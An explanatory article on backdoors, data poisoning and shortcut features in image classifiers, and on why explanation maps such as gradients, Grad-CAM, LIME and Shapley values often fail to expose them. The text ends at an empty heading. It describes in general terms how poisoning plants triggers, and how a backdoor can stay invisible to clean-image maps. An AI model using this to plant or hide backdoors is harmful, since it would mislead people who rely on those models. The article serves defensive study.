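# Backdoors and spurious correlations in image classifiers: why explanation maps often fail to reveal them

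## Backdoors, shortcuts and explanation maps

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest radiograph. A training procedure derives its decision rule from thousands of labelled examples, and the rule can give right answers for a bad reason. It may depend on a mark that one hospital's technicians leave on their films, or on a pattern that someone deliberately planted among the examples. Explanation maps, which colour the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered for a prediction, are a popular tool for finding such faults. They have revealed some well-known ones, but in controlled tests they have also missed many, including some where the mark or pattern was plainly visible.

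### What a classifier takes in and gives out

Most current research on these faults concerns convolutional neural networks. These networks take an image as a grid of numbers and process it through a series of layers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528 numbers because each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue. In a convolutional layer, small grids of weights called filters slide across the previous layer's output, and each filter responds to one local pattern wherever it occurs. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes.

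The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, which can be any size and either sign. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a network gives "horse", "car" and "dog" logits of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the network classifies the image as "horse". Each probability depends on all the logits, so the probability of "horse" can rise only because the logit for "car" has fallen. An explanation method can explain either the logit or the probability, and the two maps may differ.

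Training adjusts the network's weights, often millions of them, to bring its outputs closer to the correct labels. The labels give the answer for each picture but don't specify which features the network should use to reach it.

### The hospital tag

The best-known example of what can go wrong comes from radiology. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest radiographs from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). On these data, a rule that ignored the lungs and ranked images only by hospital scored an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a random sick case ranks above a random healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on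 new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

That drop could have many causes, so the team built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. The network relied more on which hospital an image came from when the hospital was a better predictor of pneumonia. When both hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network scored 0.739 on images from the training hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all cases came from Mount Sinai, the score on the training hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

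Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the field of view, and the tokens differ between hospitals. The heatmaps that highlighted these tokens came from a second network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital, though later accounts often credit the pneumonia detector with reading the tokens. Even the second network could do without the token, since on average about 36 of the 49 subregions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The information that identified the hospital was therefore probably spread over the whole image.

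In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues give the example of an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis in radiographs and will soon be used at a hospital. The engineer does not know that the network relies on a hospital tag printed on the images.

### Shortcuts

The tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Someone who knows the subject, in this case a radiologist, has to judge whether a connection is meaningful. Many researchers call a shortcut a "spurious feature" and a model that depends on one a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' faces.

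A feature can correlate with the label in the data without a particular model using it, though these two facts are easily confused. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) bases its formal definition on this distinction. For a given task, some input features count as relevant, and a correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, however strong it is. A spurious correlation becomes a problem only when a model bases its decisions on it. For example, a network may ignore the tags on radiographs even if they correlate with the label.

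Some of these correlations also exist outside the dataset, as when waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. Others come from data collection, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. The hospital tag also comes from data collection.

Good test scores offer little protection against shortcuts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show why with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Both rules give the same answers on pictures with the training layout, so no number of such pictures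 can distinguish them. Developers usually split one collection at random into training and test images, which guarantees that both sets share a layout. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, still count this among the main reasons faulty models pass evaluation.

### Backdoors and data poisoning

A backdoor is an association that someone has deliberately planted in a model so that it outputs a chosen class (the target class) whenever a certain feature (the trigger) is present. Some authors call backdoors "trojans".

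Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means tampering with the training examples. They add the trigger to a small share of the images and typically relabel those images as the target class. The network learns to associate the trigger with that class during ordinary training, because a pattern that always comes with one label is easy to learn. In "clean-label" variants, the attacker leaves the labels alone but generally has to poison more images. These attacks are possible because many developers train on data gathered from the web or download finished networks from strangers.

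Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the first demonstration of a backdoor in an image classifier. Their traffic-sign network classified more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed-limit signs. When they put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Accuracy on clean images, those without the trigger, was almost no help in detecting the backdoors. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues planted 90 different backdoors, and the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell slightly. A test set without triggers never sets off the planted behaviour, so that behaviour adds no errors. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) defines a backdoor attack as one that changes predictions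 when the trigger is present and leaves performance on ordinary inputs roughly unchanged. The US standards agency NIST (2025) points out that cruder forms of poisoning, which aim to ruin a model altogether, do show up in standard accuracy figures.

Planting backdoors sometimes lowers a network's accuracy on clean images, those without a trigger. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve backdoors in one network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For the triggers that consisted of a small patch, they altered one training image in 3,000. Accuracy on clean images dropped by 2.9 percentage points. A buyer might notice that drop, but only with the original network for comparison.

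The attack success rate does expose a backdoor. It is the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once the trigger is added. With a smiley-face patch added, the same network classified 95.8% of images as "bullfrog". Defenders can't compute this rate because they don't know the trigger.

### How far the two resemble each other

Backdoors and shortcuts are both features that a network has learned to associate with a label. Adebayo and colleagues measure reliance on a shortcut with what is effectively an attack success rate. They add the tag to images that lacked it and count how often the prediction changes to the class associated with the tag.

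Khaddaj and colleagues go further and argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto training pictures of cats, leaving the labels correct, and the hat became a working trigger for "cat". They also found triggers that nobody had planted. ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, has a "tennis ball" class, and adding a tennis ball to another picture can be enough to change the prediction.

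Backdoors and shortcuts differ in ways that affect what an explanation map can be expected to show. The obvious difference is intent, since an attacker can choose a trigger that reviewers will overlook. Frequency probably matters more in practice. A shortcut recurs in the developer's own data, so someone looking through radiographs will eventually see a tag, but an artificial trigger may be absent from every image the defender has.

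Models also tend to learn planted triggers strongly. Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature's strength as the change in the model's output, on images with that feature, when one more such image is added to the training set. For example, an extra picture of a rare dog breed helps a great deal with that breed, while an extra picture containing grass changes little. They propose treating the trigger as the strongest feature in the data. Casper and colleagues likewise describe planted associations as particularly strongly learned, but there were clear exceptions in their own network. Patches and altered visual styles succeeded on 82% to 100% of images, whereas triggers made of everyday objects, such as a fork or a doughnut, succeeded on only 31% to 43%. An explanation map should easily reveal a visible trigger that the model has learned strongly, which is why researchers use planted triggers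 to test maps.

### Explanation maps and the early successes

An explanation map, also called a saliency map or feature attribution map, is an image-sized grid of scores for how much each pixel mattered to one prediction. The scores are displayed in colour over the picture, where they form bright and dark regions that a person can read at a glance. "Mattered" has several competing definitions, and each leads to a different formula.

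Explanation maps appeal to developers because they might reveal faults nobody thought to test for. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, note that a developer who already suspects that a model relies on a watermark can compare its predictions on images with and without it. But nobody can list every possible artefact in advance, so developers train the model, look at its maps and hope they will highlight anything odd. Two demonstrations did much to encourage that hope.

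*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced the explanation method LIME and tested it on a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies. The researchers trained the classifier on only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanation maps, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or background as a possible cue. After seeing the maps, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the cue.

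The result is real but modest. Nearly half the students had guessed the answer from the pictures alone, helped by two misclassified animals whose backgrounds revealed it, and the same people answered twice. *LIMEtree* (2020) adds a technical doubt. LIME measures a region's importance by filling it with its own average colour, which for snow is off-white. The filled patch still looks like snow, so the test may hardly have removed the snow at all. This weakens the map more than the conclusion, because the 60 extra images are separate evidence that the classifier relied on the snow.

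The second demonstration involved an accidental fault. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier for PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Its accuracy on horses was excellent, but its maps for some horse pictures concentrated on a copyright tag in the lower left corner that gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse images carried such a tag. When the team cut the tag out, the "horse" prediction weakened considerably, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the competition's organisers and entrants had overlooked the tags for years, although in the extreme case a map of a single test image could expose such a fault.

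Retellings tend to omit that the horse classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique based on image statistics, rather than a convolutional network. They also tend to leave out that the team trained a deep neural network on the same photographs, and that it based its answer on the horse and rider. Removing the tag made virtually no difference to that network's answer. However, the network wrongly relied on the padding around aeroplane pictures. The team missed this when they inspected maps by eye, and found it only with a method that clusters many maps.

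Medical researchers took up the approach. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to argue that COVID-19 detectors relied on confounding factors, and warned that tests on outside data are not enough to rule this out. Often the maps do not settle whether a model relies on shortcuts. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, the maps highlighted the lower lungs along with monitor wiring and written annotations, and the study concludes only that the wiring and annotations were "possibly" shortcuts.

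### Three different jobs

People ask at least three things of an explanation map, and success at one says little about the others.

Locating is the most limited use of an explanation map. The user already knows that an image contains a trigger or shortcut and that the model responds to it, and wants the map to mark the right pixels. This is seldom useful in itself outside research, but it can be scored exactly because the experimenter knows which pixels the map should mark. Casper and colleagues tested 16 methods on images that contained the trigger, and most struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the model.

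When confirming a shortcut, the engineer already suspects that the network relies on the hospital tag and wants to check. She can compute maps of tagged radiographs for the diagnosis that the tag would predict. These maps are useful only if they highlight the tag when the network relies on it and not otherwise. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps could detect reliance on a visible, known signal such as a tag, but did worse with a blurred background. In their tests, maps could also highlight a tag that the model did not rely on.

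The engineer in the original story suspects nothing, so she has to discover the fault. The tag must be present in the radiographs she happens to inspect, the map must mark it, and she must recognise the bright corner as a defect rather than noise. If any of these steps fails, the fault stays hidden. The copyright tag was a discovery of this kind, but the snow was not, because the researchers had put it there and chosen pictures that hinted at it. In the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, none of the methods tested reliably revealed a shortcut that the user did not already have in mind. With a backdoor, discovery can fail at the first step. If only the attacker's images carry the tag, the engineer may never see it, however many maps she studies.

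## How explanation maps are computed

Every explanation method takes a trained network, one image and one class, and gives each pixel or region a score. In the formulas below, the image is a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the network's output for class $c$ is $S_c(x)$, and the score for $x_i$ is $R_i$.

### Two meanings of importance

Suppose an image has only two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and the model's output is $f = 3a + b$. If $a = 0.1$ (nearly black) and $b = 1$ (white), the output is 1.3.

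One way to score the pixels is by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. The gradient is 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so $a$ ranks first. Another way is by how much of the current output depends on each pixel. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the output by 0.3, while setting $b$ to zero lowers it by 1, so $b$ ranks first. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value also gives 0.3 and 1.

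Both rankings are valid. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls the first kind of score local and the second global. In its example, a person's future capital is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An extra dollar adds more capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the person put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, the first contributed $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000.

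A global score also depends on the value that replaces a removed pixel. If that value is white instead of black, removing $a$ raises the output from 1.3 to 4, so $a$ scores −2.7. Pixel $b$ is already white, so it scores 0. The replacement value is called a baseline, and most of the methods below need one.

### Gradients and SmoothGrad

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, works backwards from the output through the layers and finds how much a tiny change in each number would alter the output. Training applies it to the weights, but it works equally well on the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to make one of the earliest kinds of explanation map for these networks:

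$$R_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

In a model whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A network is far more complicated, but very close to a given image it behaves roughly like a weighted sum, with the gradient supplying the weights. Each pixel has three colour values, each with its own weight, and the map uses the size of the largest. It marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the class score most.

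Gradient maps tend to look like scattered dots. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between almost identical images. They added noise too faint for a person to see, and the gradient at a single pixel changed considerably although the network still classified the picture correctly. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of $N$ noisy copies:

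$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial S_c(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $\varepsilon_k$ is fresh random noise for each copy. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged this by eye and acknowledged that the dots might correctly describe a network that uses scattered pixels. So a cleaner map is not necessarily more faithful, meaning closer to what the model uses.

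Gradient times input turns the local score into a global one:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

If the model is a weighted sum, multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient gives exactly what that pixel contributes to the total. A pixel with the value zero therefore always scores zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if zero stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

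### Integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero even where a pixel has had a large effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although the output would be 0 without the input. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually a black one, and gradually fades it into the real image. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in each pixel:

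$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

The scores for all pixels add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. A sum over 20 to 300 intermediate images usually approximates the integral to within 5%.

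An integrated-gradients map divides up the difference between the network's outputs for the image and for a baseline, so the map depends on which baseline is used. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and that the network scores near zero. Both a black image and an image of random noise meet these conditions. A variant called expected gradients avoids choosing a single baseline by averaging over many training images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used 200 training images in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*.

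Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable pixels alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it gives four other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. Such proofs show that a method follows from certain principles, but someone still has to judge whether those principles capture what a classifier relies on.

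### Modified backward passes

Most convolutional networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal back through a ReLU only if the unit's input $z$ was positive. The "deconvnet" of Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ignores $z$ and instead blocks any backward signal $g$ that is negative. Guided Backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, applies both rules:

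$$\text{gradient: } g\cdot[z>0] \qquad \text{deconvnet: } g\cdot[g>0] \qquad \text{guided: } g\cdot[z>0]\cdot[g>0]$$

A bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. For example, the ordinary gradient keeps a backward signal of −2 at an active unit, while the other two rules set it to 0.

Guided Backpropagation highlights a pixel only if it connects to the output through active units with a positive effect at every step, as *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains. The maps are sharp and often look convincing. But *Striving for Simplicity*, which introduced the method, notes that the result is not a true gradient, so a bright pixel does not correspond to any particular change in the output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog for which Guided Backpropagation produces nearly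 identical "cat" and "dog" maps.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network, and each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to it. DeepLIFT does the same with differences from a baseline. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common version of LRP is equivalent to gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs.

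LRP and DeepLIFT can also produce different scores for two networks that give the same output for every input, because their rules depend on a network's internal structure. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrated this with two small networks. Someone who wants to know how a model behaves would presumably want the same scores for both.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to things like parts of objects but their outputs are still laid out like an image. In VGG, a widely used network, each filter in this layer produces a 14 by 14 grid. The grid from filter $k$ is written $A^k$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in it.

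Backpropagation runs from the class's logit back to this layer and no further, which gives a gradient for every cell. Averaging these over a filter's grid gives a single weight for that filter:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The method then adds up the grids according to their weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

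Finally, Grad-CAM stretches the map to the size of the image. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell of the original map covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so the smooth outlines come from the stretching. If a filter that responds to manes has a large positive weight for "horse", the map will tend to be bright wherever that filter is active.

Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals in the Grad-CAM map to zero because those areas probably belong to other classes. They also multiply the map by a Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail, and they call the result Guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM separated the cat from the dog, which Guided Backpropagation alone did not.

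The filter that responds most strongly to an image may not be detecting what the prediction depends on most. Zeiler and Fergus examined a picture of a car in which the most active filter in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but covering a wheel hurt the prediction most. Grad-CAM's weights are meant to correct for this, but each weight is an average over the whole grid and describes only the effect of small changes in the filter's response.

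### Occlusion

Covering the wheel is an example of occlusion, the most direct method. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across each picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. The score of a patch $P$ is the drop in the output when the square covers it:

$$R_P = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } P \text{ covered})$$

In one photograph, covering a Pomeranian's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply. When the face was covered but the ball remained visible, the network classified the image as "tennis ball".

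Occlusion scores are easy to interpret because each is a measured change in the network's output. They are slow to compute, since the network has to run again for every position of the square, and they depend on the square's size. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. The network has also probably never seen a photograph with a grey square in it. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the output may drop simply because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data.

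### LIME and Shapley values

LIME, the method behind the husky and wolf maps, blanks out many regions at once. It first divides the picture into "superpixels", which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. It then makes many copies of the picture with random sets of superpixels blanked out and records the network's probability for the class on each copy. Last, it fits a simple linear model that predicts these probabilities from the superpixels still present. *Why Should I Trust You?* chooses the weights $w$ of this model to minimise

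$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $f(z)$ is the network's probability for it, and $z'$ lists which superpixels are present (1) or blanked out (0). The factor $\pi_x(z)$ makes copies that resemble the original count for more. The weight of each superpixel becomes its score, and LIME usually keeps only a limited number of them.

LIME's default settings are 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies of the image, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019). There are about $10^{15}$ ways to blank out 50 superpixels, so the scores are estimates from a tiny sample. All pixels in a superpixel share one score, so the segmentation determines which regions LIME can mark, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains. A model can also rely on a rule that doesn't depend on any particular region.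 *Why Should I Trust You?* gives the example of a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are pixels or regions. Starting from a baseline, the calculation adds the regions one at a time in every possible order, and a region's score is the average change in the output when it joins:

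$$R_i = \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

The sum runs over every set $T$ of the other regions, and $v(T)$ is the output when only the regions in $T$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those regions come before region $i$. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the framework that made such scores popular. Because the number of sets is again enormous, the SHAP software estimates the scores from a sample of the sets.

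The scores depend on what fills the gaps left by the absent regions. The options include fixed values, such as all zeros or an average image, and random draws from the data. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) also lists draws that take the visible features into account. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), these versions are not interchangeable because each makes different assumptions about the data. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found that they can give very different results, and that some give credit to features the model never uses. For example, suppose a hospital tag usually appears with diseased lungs. If the software fills in the lungs to suit the visible tag, adding the tag makes the lungs look more diseased. The tag then gets a positive score even if the model doesn't use it.

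### Where the methods disagree

The table below shows the results of five methods on the earlier function and on $\min(c, d)$, the smaller of two pixel values. The second function is a little like a detector that needs two features at once. The baseline is zero throughout.

| Method | $3a+b$ at $a=0.1$, $b=1$ | $\min(c,d)$ at $c=1$, $d=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
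| Integrated gradients | 0.3 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 0.3 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.3 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

For the weighted sum, all the methods except the plain gradient give the same result. For the minimum, they give three different results. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $c$, because $c$ is the smaller value all the way from the baseline to the image. Occlusion gives full credit to both inputs, because removing either brings the output to zero. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer their integrated gradients result to the Shapley one.

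A better formula would not solve this problem. Ideally, the scores of any set of pixels would add up to the effect of removing that set. But removing $c$ alone lowers the output by 1, removing $d$ alone lowers it by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, so no pair of scores can match all three effects. More generally, Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared can have this property for sets of every size unless the model behaves like a weighted sum, and image classifiers generally do not.

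### Choices before a map appears on screen

Even with one method, the user makes several choices that can change the map. The first is which class to explain. Most maps explain the predicted class, but a photograph of someone riding a horse has one map for "horse" and another for "person". For an image with a backdoor trigger, the map for the target class is usually the relevant one.

The next choice is between the logit and the probability. Grad-CAM as first published explains the logit, while LIME explains the probability. The gradient of the probability $p_k$ of class $k$ involves the logits $z_j$ of every class:

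$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x_i} = p_k\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j p_j\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The network in the earlier example gave "horse" 84% and "car" 11%. Suppose that brightening a certain pixel lowers the "car" logit at a rate of 1 and affects no other logit. This pixel scores zero in a map of the "horse" logit but about 0.1 in a map of the "horse" probability. The ranking of features can change too. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) gives an example in which two features have equal Shapley values for a model's raw score but unequal ones for its probability.

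Many methods produce positive and negative scores, and the user can show the signed scores or only their absolute values. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, but often not for ordinary photographs, where a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one can have gradients of opposite sign. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet. The sign also matters when merging the scores for a pixel's three colour values. Scores of 2 and −2 cancel out if the software adds them, but the pixel looks important if the software takes the largest absolute value.

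Computing a map also involves converting scores to colours. A few pixels often have far higher gradients than the rest, which can leave nearly the whole map black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the scores at the 99th percentile. On a 224 by 224 image, this gives the top 500 or so pixels the same maximum brightness, so the map no longer shows which of them scored highest.

Software then commonly rescales each map to a fixed range, as Adebayo and colleagues did before comparing maps in their debugging tests. When it stretches every map to the full range, the brightest spot is equally bright whether the underlying score was large or tiny, so brightness cannot be compared between images. Some software also multiplies the scores by the picture, which can make the picture's own edges look like part of the explanation.

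These settings have no agreed standard. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) tested several of them on networks with planted triggers and found that the best setting depended on the family of methods.

### From a bright region to a claim about the model

A bright region shows a mathematical property of the model near one image, or along a path between that image and a baseline. The claim "the model relies on the hospital tag" is about how predictions behave across many images. A bright region may not support such a claim, even for a model as simple as $f = 3a + b$. If $a$ is 0.1 in every image, it never makes two predictions differ, although its gradient is three times that of $b$. If $a$ varies between 0 and 1, it can change the output by as much as 3, although gradient times input ranks it second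 in the image above. Neither the gradient map nor the gradient-times-input map shows how $a$ varies across images.

A surprising map has more than one possible cause. Sundararajan and colleagues made a map of a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, and it highlighted part of the leaf as well as the insect. The network may use leaves as a clue to butterflies, or the method may have produced a misleading map. They found that the empirical tests they considered could not distinguish between these two possibilities, so they turned to mathematical principles instead.

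Evidence that a model relies on a feature has to come from something other than an explanation map. The most direct test is to change the feature and see whether the prediction changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag.

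## When the inspected images do not contain the trigger or shortcut

An engineer can test for a hospital tag by pasting it onto other radiographs only if she knows about the tag. Otherwise, she can only study maps of the images she has, which may all be clean images, containing neither the trigger nor the shortcut. A simple mathematical argument shows that maps of clean images can look normal even when the network has a serious fault. The argument relies on an assumption that trained networks only partly meet, so only experiments can show how much the maps reveal in practice.

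### A detector that stays silent

Suppose a normal network gives an image $x$ the score $f(x)$ for "bullfrog", and a backdoored network gives it

$$g(x) = f(x) + 100\max\big(0,\ t(x) - 0.9\big)$$

Here $t(x)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely any part of the image matches a smiley-face patch. When the patch is present, $t$ is 1 and the "bullfrog" score rises by 10. On a clean image, $t$ might be 0.2. The extra term is then zero and stays zero if any pixel changes slightly. The two networks therefore have the same score and the same gradient, so their gradient maps are identical.

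Other methods also run the network on altered copies of the image. SmoothGrad uses noisy copies, integrated gradients uses faded ones, and occlusion, LIME and Shapley values use copies with parts covered or replaced. Let $P(x)$ be the set of all the images that a method feeds to the network in order to explain $x$. Each of these methods computes its map only from the outputs or gradients at those images, so

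$$g = f \text{ near every image in } P(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad R_i^{\,g}(x) = R_i^{\,f}(x) \text{ for every pixel } i$$

A different formula applied to the same outputs would not reveal the backdoor, because the outputs contain no information about it. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation also use the network's inner layers, so they can produce different maps for two networks with the same outputs. But they would miss this backdoor too, because its detector behaves like an inactive ReLU and passes nothing on.

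The argument fails if the explanation method happens to create the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a black square in one corner. The all-black baseline of integrated gradients contains that square, so the backdoored network gives the baseline 10 extra points. By completeness, the scores in its map then total 10 less than those in the normal network's map, and the whole difference falls on the corner pixels. Similarly, a grey occluding square could act as a grey trigger. A defender can't rely on this, because a faded or noisy copy of a clean image is very unlikely to contain a smiley face or the letters of a hospital tag.

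### Traces left by training

Training adjusts all the weights together rather than attaching a separate detector to an otherwise unchanged network, so learning a trigger can also change how the network responds to clean images. Two networks can have almost the same accuracy on clean images and still have different gradients on those images.

In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) trained simple networks on handwritten digits after adding a pattern to the top left corner of 0, 10, 100 or 2,000 images from one class. The weights on the corner pixels were near zero when no images were altered, and grew as the number of altered images rose. Yet across all the digit networks in their main experiment, accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.6% and 98.3%.

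These weights could leave a faint mark in a plain gradient map of a clean digit. A unit that receives signals from the corner also receives signals from the digit, and if the digit activates it, the gradient at the corner is no longer zero. Gradient times input and integrated gradients from a black baseline would not show this mark, because the corner of a clean digit image is black and therefore scores zero.

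### How many images someone would have to check

The alternative is to find an image that does contain the shortcut. If a share $q$ of the images contains it and someone checks $n$ images at random, the chance of seeing at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a shortcut appears in 1 of every 3,000 images, someone who checks 100 random images has about a 3% chance of seeing it. They would need to check about 2,080 images for an even chance and nearly 9,000 for a 95% chance. The copyright tag was far easier to find because it appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs, so ten random horse photographs would include at least one tag 89% of the time.

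Searching the right class helps a great deal. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to 1 in 3,000 training images and relabels them all as "bullfrog", in a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size. A quarter of the images labelled "bullfrog" are then poisoned, and someone who looked at ten of them would probably find a poisoned one. But this works only for someone who has the poisoned training data and thinks to check that class. For someone who downloaded the finished network and has only clean images, $q$ is zero, and checking more of them will not help.

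Networks can learn a shortcut that appears in only a few training images. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri measured the share of test images for which adding a pattern raised the predicted probability of the associated class by more than 0.1. With a strong pattern of random noise, this share rose significantly when only three of the 50,000 or 60,000 training images contained the pattern. This held for all three datasets and both classes tested in each. If three of 60,000 training images contain the pattern, someone checking 100 at random has a 0.5% chance of seeing one.

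The researchers found a similar effect with natural features. They removed every picture with a certain setting, such as autumn, from a collection of photographs, then put back ten that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, this significantly affected how often the network assigned other objects in that setting to that object's class. The ten photographs made up less than 0.02% of the training data.

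### Networks with planted shortcuts

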